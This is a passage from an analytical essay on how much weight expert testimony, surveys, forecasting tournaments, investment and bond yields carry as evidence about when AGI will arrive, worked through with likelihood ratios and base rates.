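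By O'Hanlon's revised ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies made only moderate progress. A forecaster who predicted moderate progress for all 29 would have been right 24 times, compared with his 19, but would have missed the revolutions in computer hardware, computer software and robotics. Those three may have mattered more than the other 26 combined. Simply counting correct answers favors a doubter who says no to everything, just as it favored the forecaster in Brier's example who never predicted rain.

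O'Hanlon graded himself using loose categories, so the numbers deserve little weight. His explanation of his errors is more useful. He had judged each technology separately, so he underestimated robotics, which advanced as small, cheap computers and other components improved together. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable those computers would make the armed forces to attack. A doubter who checks each part of a machine and finds none ready can likewise underestimate how far the parts will improve together.

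No published dataset appears to use the same rules to grade large numbers of real predictions that technologies would arrive and real predictions that they would not. Kott and Perconti note that their study, like most others, did not count technologies that arrived without anyone in the sample predicting them, though they consider such missed arrivals as serious as false predictions. Until somebody collects both kinds of error, evidence that enthusiasts are often wrong can't show that doubters are wrong less often.

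### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

People who distrust expert denials rely on a few well-known stories rather than a dataset. The philosopher Toby Ord tells three in his book *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses the same three in an essay on why AGI may arrive without a clear warning.

- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the very next morning.
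- In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Within four years Fermi was in charge of the first one.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years. The two of them flew in 1903.

Ord concludes that when leading scientists confidently dismiss a technology, people should doubt that it will arrive, but should not bet their survival on it never arriving. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that even while Fermi's reactor was running, anyone outside the project probably felt that nuclear energy was still 50 years away. He expects something similar with AGI.

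Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, accepts much of what both men conclude but finds the stories less clear than they seem. Some of the complications come from Ord's footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard and set him looking for a way to prove it wrong, so the two events were not a coincidence. Historians also dispute the exact timing, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. The Wright story rests on a 1908 speech in which Wilbur recalled a private remark from 1901. He may have embellished the story, misremembered it, or been in a bad mood when he made the remark.

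Context matters most in Fermi's case. When someone asked him what he meant by a remote possibility, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Rabi's point was about when to act and didn't depend on the number being wrong. A ten per cent forecast for an event that happened has a poor Brier score of 0.81, but one case can't show whether Fermi was badly calibrated.

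Several of Aird's readers defended the original argument. One said that if a denial can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict than Ord claimed. Another pointed out that in 1939 Fermi still thought failure was nine times as likely as success, so he must have lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. The same reader argued that a reasonable estimate does the public little good if the expert describes it in words that suggest a much lower one.

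The last of these replies is the strongest. Most people who heard "remote possibility" would have guessed a probability well below 10%, so the phrase would have misled them however good Fermi's private judgement was. But this problem is easy to fix. Fermi gave a number as soon as someone asked for one, and a listener can ask any doubter to do the same.

Aird's main objection is to how the cases were chosen. People who went looking for experts' mistakes found a few, but they would almost certainly have done so whether experts are usually wrong or almost always right. If experts had publicly dismissed 1,000 technologies and been right 99% of the time, they would have made about ten mistakes, and the chance of at least four would be about 99%. If they had been right only half the time, they would have made about 500 mistakes, and at least four would be certain. The likelihood ratio between the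 two possibilities is almost exactly 1, so the stories are almost no evidence for either over the other. They refute only the view that experts are never wrong, though Aird concedes that many people may start from something close to that view.

Another reader answered that even hand-picked cases matter if the pool is small. Perhaps only 100 inventions in history have been truly important. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, and both surprised almost the whole world, then at least 2% of important inventions did.

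This reply is correct, but it answers a different question from Aird's. Suppose experts dismissed 20 of 100 important inventions before they arrived, along with 380 other ideas that never came to anything. Their dismissals would be right 95% of the time (380 out of 400), even though they had dismissed one important invention in five. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular dismissal needs the 95% figure. People often quote the famous cases as if they settled that question, but those cases bear on the one-in-five figure, which measures how often experts dismiss inventions that turn out to be important.

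Nuclear weapons are also an unusual example of surprise. Governments developed them in wartime secrecy, so the lack of public signs meant little. Aird notes that British, German and Soviet leaders all had their own programmes, and that the Soviets knew of the American one. Most of the people who were surprised in 1945 had never had a chance to see the evidence.

### Has AI always been overhyped?

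Doubters about AGI can also cite famous mistakes. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 they could not. Many people conclude that AI has always been overhyped and that new predictions deserve no more belief than the old ones.

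Predictions about artificial intelligence have been wrong in both directions. The boldest predictions of general machine intelligence came from the field's first two decades. The next great boom, in the early 1980s, was largely about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to narrow tasks such as diagnosing a fault. Predictions from that boom also proved too hopeful, but they were mostly about what companies could sell, not about machines that match people at everything. Other predictions were too cautious. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat the best players. One did so in 2016.

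These examples suffer from the selection problem that Aird described, whichever side uses them. The graded samples are a better guide, and they give no sign that forecasts about computing are especially exaggerated. Forecasts about computers and robots came true more often than forecasts about other technologies, and robotics was the only technology on O'Hanlon's list that he seriously underestimated. But few of those forecasts concerned anything like AGI, so we can't conclude from them that predictions of AGI are reliable.

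Even if every past prediction of AGI had failed, that record would be weaker evidence against a new prediction than it seems. Suppose that in every decade some enthusiast announces AGI within 20 years, whether or not it is near. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a listener's estimate of whether AGI is near. To lower that estimate, she would need evidence that enthusiasts make such announcements more often when AGI is far away than when it is close.

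Davidson's formula already lowers the forecast to account for the years that have passed without AGI. Simon's prediction failed because AGI did not arrive between 1965 and 1985, so a doubter who lowers her estimate for those 20 years, and then lowers it again because Simon was wrong, counts the same evidence twice.

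## What expert testimony adds

An expert's forecast is better evidence than an enthusiast's routine announcement of AGI only to the extent that it depends on the facts. A listener can measure this by asking how much more likely the expert would be to say "soon" if the technology were near than if it were far off.

Suppose a fusion researcher gives a yes or no to anyone who asks whether a fusion station will sell power by 2040. She has an 80% chance of saying yes if one will and a 20% chance of saying yes if none will. Her yes has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should raise a listener's estimate from 20% to 50%. Her no is equally strong evidence in the other direction and should lower the estimate from 20% to about 6%.

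A listener must also allow for the chance that the speaker's opinion has little to do with the facts. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use a model in which a source's report depends both on whether the claim is true and on whether the source is reliable. The content of the message and the reliability of the source then combine into a single likelihood ratio, and in two experiments people's judgements followed the pattern that the model predicts. Let r be the probability that the speaker is as reliable as the researcher, and let b be the probability that an unreliable speaker says "soon" regardless of what is coming. Then

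Likelihood ratio of "soon" = [0.8r + b(1 − r)] / [0.2r + b(1 − r)]

Now the speaker heads a fusion company and has shares to sell, which weakens her yes as evidence much more than her no. If r is 50% and b is 90%, her yes has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 and raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 28%. If she says that no station will open by 2040, her answer favours non-arrival by a factor of 3 and lowers the estimate from 20% to 8%.

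The same formula applies to a physicist who has spent 20 years telling audiences that fusion will not work. She has no shares, but she would be embarrassed if a fusion station opened. If she has the same 50% chance of being reliable, and a 90% chance of saying "not soon" out of habit when she isn't, her "no" lowers the listener's estimate from 20% to only 14%, while an admission that fusion is coming would raise it to 43%. People who dismiss the company head because of her shares should discount the physicist too, unless they have reason to think that money distorts forecasts more than pride does.

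An expert's record of scored forecasts is a better guide to reliability than guesses about motives. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that people who forecast accurately tend to keep doing so. However, their data came from two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and few experts on fusion or AI have a comparable record.

### Ten voices that agree

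If ten experts reach their opinions independently and each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Ten people expecting a fusion power station should not make anyone that sure there will be one. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each expert has evidence that the others lack or makes mistakes that the others do not.

Suppose ten experts have all read the same results from a pilot reactor, and each repeats what the results suggest. If the results are misleading, all ten are wrong together, so their agreement is worth no more than one opinion. If one independent opinion multiplies the odds by 4, ten experts who draw on three independent sets of results multiply them by 4³, or 64. That is still strong evidence, but an eleventh expert who has read only those results adds nothing. An expert who checks the measurements herself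 does add something, because she might have found an error.

People also choose their fields. Suppose that of 1,000 physics graduates, 300 will come to believe in fusion by 2040 if it is on course, and 150 will if it isn't. A randomly chosen graduate's belief then has a likelihood ratio of 2. But if only the believers take jobs in fusion laboratories, everyone there will expect fusion by 2040 whether or not it is on course, so their agreement is not evidence either way. The number of people who joined would be informative, although it also depends on how much governments and companies pay them. Selection affects doubters too, so someone who gathers opinions from physicists who left fusion research will mostly hear that it is hopeless.

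Tech Brew (2025) quotes researchers who surveyed AI scientists and concluded that the loudest voices in the public debate include company leaders, evangelists and self-proclaimed experts. The researchers found more uncertainty among the people closest to the technology. An article that quotes ten confident experts may therefore reflect the journalist's choice of sources more than the views of the field.

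Researchers can check whether money distorts the forecasts of a whole profession. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists give numerical forecasts and written reasons. Members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions, answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The heads of leading AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert. But the differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant, so working in the industry was not by itself associated with bolder forecasts.

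The company heads may still be biased. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the heads of those companies have far more money at stake than most of their staff. But the heads also know about unreleased systems, which might justify their earlier dates. A listener who can't tell whether those dates come from inside knowledge or self-interest should give some weight to both explanations.

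### Clarke's first law

In 1962, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed his first law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Clarke blames many such denials on "failures of nerve" in the passage reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). His example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible even though other writers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics.

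The law can be true even if scientists aren't timid. Suppose scientists judge 100 proposed inventions, 90 of which are physically possible, and are right about 80% of the possible ones and 80% of the impossible ones.

| Verdict | Really possible | Really impossible | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible" | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| "Impossible" | 18 | 8 | 31% |

These scientists fit Clarke's law, since they are almost certainly right when they call an invention possible and probably wrong when they call it impossible. Yet the two verdicts are equally strong evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The difference in reliability comes entirely from the assumption that most of the inventions were possible. If the 100 were mostly perpetual motion machines and only ten were possible, the last column would be reversed, and a scientist who said "impossible" would be right 97% of the time.

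Clarke's own explanation also requires that eminent scientists call possible things impossible too readily. If they did so 40% of the time instead of 20%, and still recognised 80% of the impossible inventions, the likelihood ratio of their "impossible" would drop from 4 to 2. They may well be too quick to say it, but a few famous denials can't establish that, for the same reason that the stories about Rutherford and Fermi can't establish how often experts are wrong.

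Clarke's law also doesn't cover dates. A scientist can say that fusion power is possible without predicting that it will arrive by 2040, and a doubter can agree with her about the physics but expect no power station by then. When a forecast has a deadline, the base rate usually favours the doubter. Suppose 20 of 100 technologies will arrive by their forecast dates, and experts again judge 80% of each kind correctly. They will say "it will arrive in time" about 32 of them and be right in 16 cases (50%). They will say "it won't" about the other 68 and be right in 64 cases (94%). Their positive forecasts are therefore less reliable than their negative ones, which is the opposite of Clarke's pattern.

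Geoffrey Hinton's best-known forecast shows how much the two questions can differ. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was 68 and as distinguished as anyone in his field, so he fits Clarke's description. Hospitals now use many programs that read scans, but they had not replaced their radiologists by 2021 and still employ and train radiologists at the end of 2026.

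Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This reasonably defends the view that a machine can learn to read scans. It does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because a student choosing a career in 2016 needed to know when machines would be good enough and whether reading images was most of the job. Hinton's expertise covered the first question much better than the second. A single forecast that people remember because it failed is weak evidence of his general reliability.

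### How the wording of a question moves the answer

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking many experts the same question, including those whom journalists never call. But small changes in a question can change the answers more than a year of news does. The clearest example remains the October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the results, which are now mainly of historical interest as forecasts.

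Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Grace and colleagues found the 69-year gap surprising and don't know its cause. They point out two differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named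 a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Listing hard cases may have made full automation seem further off, as Tversky and Koehler's theory of unpacking would predict.

The form of the answer also had a large effect. Half of the researchers gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% or 90%. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Enthusiasts and doubters could therefore both quote the survey accurately in support of their views.

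A similar survey in 2022 had put the date for all tasks at 2060, so the forecast moved by 13 years in 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Changing the answer format moved it by 17 years, and replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved it by 69.

Answers that shift this easily can't have a high likelihood ratio. If a researcher says "within 20 years" or "not for 30" depending on how she is asked, her answer partly reflects the question format. Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, so many were probably forming an opinion as they filled in the survey. The public's answers can vary much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two formats.

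The wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. LEAP described three possible worlds in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the first version of their report, published in November 2025, that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the experts had estimated what *percentage of the panel* would choose that scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

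Two experts with very different beliefs could both expect an average of 23% of the panel to say that rapid progress has happened. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to say it has happened if it has, and 15% if it hasn't. Her average is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%. The other gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects shares of 80% and 4%, for an average of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%.

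Readers on an internet forum noticed the mismatch within two weeks, and the institute had corrected the text by early December. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a sound reason for asking this odd question, because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 even if people are still arguing about whether progress was rapid. However, at least one forecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question and given his own probability of rapid progress. The corrected report therefore still relies on data that mix answers to two different questions.

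Another difficulty is that even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Experts who expected less than that had no lower scenario to choose, so a vote for "slow" may have meant anything from considerable progress to none. These difficulties don't affect the panel's many simpler questions, such as how much electricity AI will use.

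### What happened when the forecasts came due

The best test of expert testimony so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast dangers to humanity and nearer-term events in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes three stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts to debate and revise their forecasts again. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument.

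*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If each group had treated the other's opinion as evidence, their estimates should have moved closer together.

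Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts won't be tested for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Tiredness is another possible explanation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants recalled having little energy left when the groups merged. Either way, someone who hears both groups can't assume that each has properly considered what the other knows.

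By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts answering questions in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

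Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
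| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their knowledge of AI helped to some extent. But the four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four outcomes.

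In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

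The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Assuming either that experts exaggerate or that they are too cautious would have improved the forecasts in one field and worsened them in the other. Anyone correcting for experts' past errors should use their record in the relevant field, though one surprising technology may account for most of that record.

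Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

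An expert who only extends a trend adds little for someone who already knows the trend. If she expects cheaper batteries because batteries have become cheaper every year, a listener who has seen those prices should hardly change his estimate. The expert adds something when she knows why the trend might break, or when there is no trend to extend, as with a machine that has never worked. The tournament's resolved questions provide little evidence about cases without a trend.

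A good short-range forecasting record is evidence of care and sound judgement, but it doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, and people with equally good records still disagreed about the distant future.

A survey about AI in 2025 produced a similar result. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media posts. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, typically five years or less. They were strongly self-selected. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

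| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
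| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts did not exaggerate progress overall. They were close on two of the tests, too high on one and too low on the other two, and they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but revenue also grew faster than the doubling or tripling many of them expected. They did overestimate how much the public would worry.

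People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that forecasters can agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Some think that a machine that passes these tests is close to doing most jobs, while others think that the tests leave out most of what makes jobs hard. Accurate predictions of the scores can't show which view is right.

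One of LEAP's forecasts can also be compared with a result. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, already matching the forecast for 2030. However, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader of the institute's article pointed out that earlier models had between them already solved three, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

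## What investment and revenue show

Large investments in a technology may reflect a sincere belief that it is coming, since investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong, whereas people who answer a survey about AI lose nothing. But investors may also be following fashion. Whatever their reasons, their money pays for work that makes the technology more likely to arrive.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres for AI. Their combined spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. Some of the money goes on warehouses and offices, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

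Spending on research and computers makes a breakthrough more likely even if the investors have misjudged the odds. A forecaster who has already counted this spending as extra trials, as Davidson did, shouldn't raise her estimate again just because the sums are large.

### How little a large bet reveals

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a project that will earn $5 trillion if it produces AGI and nothing if it doesn't. The company breaks even if the probability of success is

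$100 billion / $5,000 billion = 2%

The spending therefore shows only that the company puts its chances at 2% or more. Many people who doubt that AGI is near would accept that estimate.

The break-even probability depends on the assumptions. If the $5 trillion arrives only after ten years, and investors want a return of 10% a year, that sum is worth about $1.9 trillion today, and the company needs a 5% chance of success. If there is no delay and the project would earn back $60 billion from ordinary products even without AGI, a chance of less than 1% is enough. Managers may also spend because they fear losing existing customers to a rival, whatever they think about AGI.

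A refusal to invest could be strong evidence that investors don't expect the technology to arrive, whereas heavy spending is only weak evidence that they do. If nobody would put up $100 billion on the original terms, investors would seem to believe that the chance of arrival was below 2%, unless they couldn't raise the money or expected competitors to take the profits.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much more productive the AI industry must become to justify the investment, assuming that companies expect to break even on the last dollar they spend. They find that it must become about 2.7 times as productive, which would add roughly 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They also describe scenarios that add as much as 58 points, but these depend on further jumps in productivity, each with an assumed 50% chance per year for two years. They chose 50% to reflect the wide spread of industry forecasts,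 so the spending itself supports only the 5-point estimate, and only if the companies have judged their prospects correctly.

A company's valuation is no easier to interpret, because it combines the chance of success with the size of the payoff. Ignoring discounts for delay and risk, a company worth $1 trillion might be certain to earn that much or have a 10% chance of earning $10 trillion. The valuation also depends on that one company's profits, which could be small even if AGI arrives, because competitors might sell it cheaply.

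Unlike investment, revenue comes from customers paying for something that already works. It is good evidence that AI is useful now, but it supports a forecast of AGI only if the products people buy today are a step towards AGI. Revenue is also not the same as profit. Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest American technology companies exceeded what their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2025, which had never happened before.

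### The argument from interest rates

Government bonds might provide better evidence about AGI than shares in AI companies do. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and AI that kills everyone. Expecting either outcome gives people less reason to save, because they would be richer later or would not live to spend the money. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract savers.

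A textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + d + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, d is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the risk of extinction is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If growth is 30% instead, the rate is 31%.

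Chow and colleagues point out that share prices give a less clear signal. Fast growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction would lower share prices. In support of their argument about bonds, they found that higher real yields tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points are not independent.

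Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. Sceptics took up the first possibility. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) proposed using interest rates and asset prices to see whether investors believed AGI was coming.

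However, the Ramsey example assumes that investors are sure of what is coming. Suppose they give a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy or end humanity well before a 30-year bond matures. After 20 years of 30% growth people would be about 190 times as rich, so the bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them, as it would if they were dead. They would therefore pay only about 80% of the usual price for the bond. Its yearly yield would rise by

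−ln(1 − 0.2)/30 = 0.0074

or about 0.7 percentage points. A 10% chance would add only 0.35 points, and a 50% chance 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think such an upheaval likely, but poor evidence that they give it no chance.

Other economists doubt that rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while people who depend on wages expect to lose and put more of their savings into safe bonds. Uncertainty also encourages saving. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point.

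Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. A cure for a disease and a doubling of wages both make people better off, but they needn't change how much people save by the same amount. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth would raise American tax revenue much more than public spending. That would make government debt safer, so investors might accept a lower yield on it.

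### What bond yields did when new models appeared

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested how investors react to AI news by examining US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major models. Yields on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas on the simple theory an impressive model should raise yields.

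The fall came mainly around releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the release dates by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier (17 dates) or later (13 dates). The fall was statistically significant only for the dates when the forecast moved earlier. Across all releases, after correcting for testing many bonds, it was significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release but not over 30.

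In the simplest model, these falls mean that investors reacted to good AI news by expecting slower growth, or by giving less probability to extreme outcomes. It seems more likely that the model leaves something out, such as the effect on wage earners or on public finances. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports another puzzling result, that yields fell around the release of closed models, which their makers keep to themselves, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

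*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of the US rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI releases, four such estimates each fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points, so AI news does not explain the rise. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of it.

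Good news about AI may push yields up or down, so their level is weak evidence about what investors expect. The low rates of 2023 supported the doubters less than they seemed to, and the higher rates of 2026 are not clear support for the enthusiasts.

### Yields in late 2026

The American ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In August the 30-year real yield was about 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Yields were therefore at a similar level in 2008, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI.

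Analysts disagree about what has pushed yields up. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may expect AI to raise productivity. The analysts Robertson interviewed put more weight on borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, already double their total for 2025, and governments were borrowing heavily too. If borrowing is the cause, borrowing to build data centres can push up yields even if bond buyers have no opinion about AGI. In that case, citing both the spending and the yields as signs of AGI counts the same evidence twice.

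Bond yields reacted differently to two recent scares about AI. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes how the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day in mid-October, to 5.10%, despite two reports of high inflation. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) finds that the yield bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting a decade from now did not fall during a sell-off of AI shares in early November. Brooks concludes that government deficits cause high long-term yields. One week of trading is thin evidence for either view. War and trade policy also affect yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows that real yields jumped after the American tariffs of April 2025 and after the start of the war with Iran.

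So many things affect bond yields that a modest change in beliefs about AI would be hard to see. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) records that the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.37 points between 5 October and 23 November, slightly more than the 0.35 points that a 10% chance of upheaval would add.

If AI did account for one percentage point of the ten-year real yield, the same calculation would put the chance of an upheaval well before 2036 at about 10%. Yields in late 2026 are therefore consistent with investors giving one a modest chance. If most investors expected one within a few years, yields would probably be higher, unless fear for wages or a desire for safety were holding them down.

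### Does fast-growing revenue shift the burden of proof?

In May 2026, people who follow AI forecasting debated online whether revenue had shifted the burden of proof to the sceptics. Those who thought it had argued that customers were paying more and more for AI, and that their purchases were harder to dismiss as hype than valuations, since people who use a product every day know whether it helps them. If revenue kept growing at close to its recent pace, they said, AI would soon make up a large share of the economy. In their view, anyone who expected AGI to be many decades away therefore had to expect a sharp slowdown and explain what would cause it.

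Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, increased its annualised revenue (roughly what it would earn in a year at its current rate) from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Reports in early May put the figure close to $45 billion. By then Anthropic alone was earning more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had been earning at the end of 2025.

Critics replied that a trend can't be used to predict the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why that cause will last. Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years. At that pace, it would reach $9 trillion in another three years and $2,700 trillion in six, about 24 times the output of the world economy. The trend must therefore break at some point, but it is unclear when.

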